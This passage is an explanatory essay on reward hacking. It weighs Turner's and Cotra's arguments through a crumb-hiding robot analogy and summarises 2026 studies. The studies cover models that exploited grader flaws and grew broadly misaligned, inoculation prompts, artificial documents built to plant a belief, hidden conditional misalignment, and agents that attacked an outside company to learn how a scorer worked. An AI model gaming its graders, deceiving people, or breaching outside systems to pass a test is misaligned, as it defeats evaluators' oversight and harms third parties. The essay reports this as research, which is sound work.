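Hiding the button would make it harder for the agent to learn to value the button press itself, but it would not correct the person's mistakes. If the person still rewards tables with crumbs under the plates, the agent may learn to value tables that look clean.

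Turner's argument suggests a reply, which is that an agent that already valued clean tables might avoid the button, just as people often refuse an addictive drug because they can foresee how it would change them. Even people who are already addicted often want to lose the craving. But these people care about other things, whereas an agent whose only rewards had ever come from the button would have little reason to resist it. If it kept learning, it would also find out that similar events, such as the press of another red button, bring no reward.

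### Why the arguments reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the agent. Turner considers an agent that has been shaped by rewards but doesn't choose its actions by predicting reward. The argument about the button applies only to an agent that can see the button being pressed, plan ahead and keep learning. Cotra assumes that the agent knows a lot about its evaluators and encounters their mistakes often enough for training to favour exploiting them.

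Developers often train large language models with policy-gradient methods, as Turner assumes, but the models have already been trained on text about graders and rewards, as Cotra assumes. Turner says he has not tried to analyse how this earlier training changes the result.

An agent can exploit one error without aiming at clicks. A robot may learn to push crumbs under plates only as a habit tied to plates. One test would be to have it work for the person who judges tables by their smell. A robot that aimed at clicks would spray lemon scent once it learned how this person judges, while a robot with only the habit would keep looking for plates. Cotra expects varied training to favour the general strategy of aiming at clicks, because memorised habits work less well in new situations.

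### Models that learned to exploit a grader

Experiments with language models can test how far the effects of such rewards spread. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models learned to get rewards by exploiting flaws in how their work was graded. Misaligned behaviour in separate evaluations rose clearly at about the time the models began exploiting these flaws. It did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to exploit the grader. The two kinds of run may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the exploits caused the rise.

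During training, some models received inoculation prompts, which presented exploiting the grader as acceptable. These models showed less misalignment than other models that had learned to exploit the grader, and about as much as models that had never learned to. This would be like telling the robot before each exercise that hiding crumbs is allowed. The person would still click when the robot hid crumbs, but the robot might not learn to deceive people elsewhere.

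This result fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the processing it strengthens. Training may strengthen following the prompt if the prompt permits the exploit, and ignoring what people want if it doesn't. The result does not refute Cotra, because the inoculated models still learned to collect the rewards, but it shows that the number of false clicks is not enough to predict how a model will behave outside training.

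*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a belief could replace the prompt, by training a model on artificial documents meant to convince it that exploiting a grader is compatible with being well aligned. The model expressed this belief significantly more often than the original model, even under adversarial prompting and in debate, and judged its own exploits more favourably. Yet the documents did not protect it from the broader misalignment, possibly because a prompt is present every time the model exploits the grader, whereas a belief from earlier documents may not affect that decision.

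A low misalignment score may not hold in every setting. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can leave the unwanted behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. If inoculation prompts have this effect, a model could behave well in ordinary tests and badly when a request resembles its training. Evaluators would need to test it with such requests too.

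None of this settles whether the models aim at reward. A model that deceives people in a test where deception earns nothing has learned something harmful, but it isn't maximising its score. Evidence that a model is interested in its grader is ambiguous too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents that attacked an outside company during a security evaluation seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scorer worked, not for the answers. They may have wanted a passing score for its own sake or treated passing as the task.

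Cotra describes a kind of experiment that would make her doubt her own argument. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising red objects, and then reward it for approaching them. Before seeing the result, they would have to predict a specific way the model would fail to collect this reward, such as by approaching purple objects. If such predictions often came true, and in many areas, she would have more reason to think that models can leave available reward uncollected. With the robot, researchers would check that it can tell which places the person can't see, reward it for hiding crumbs there, and have to predict correctly that it would do something else.
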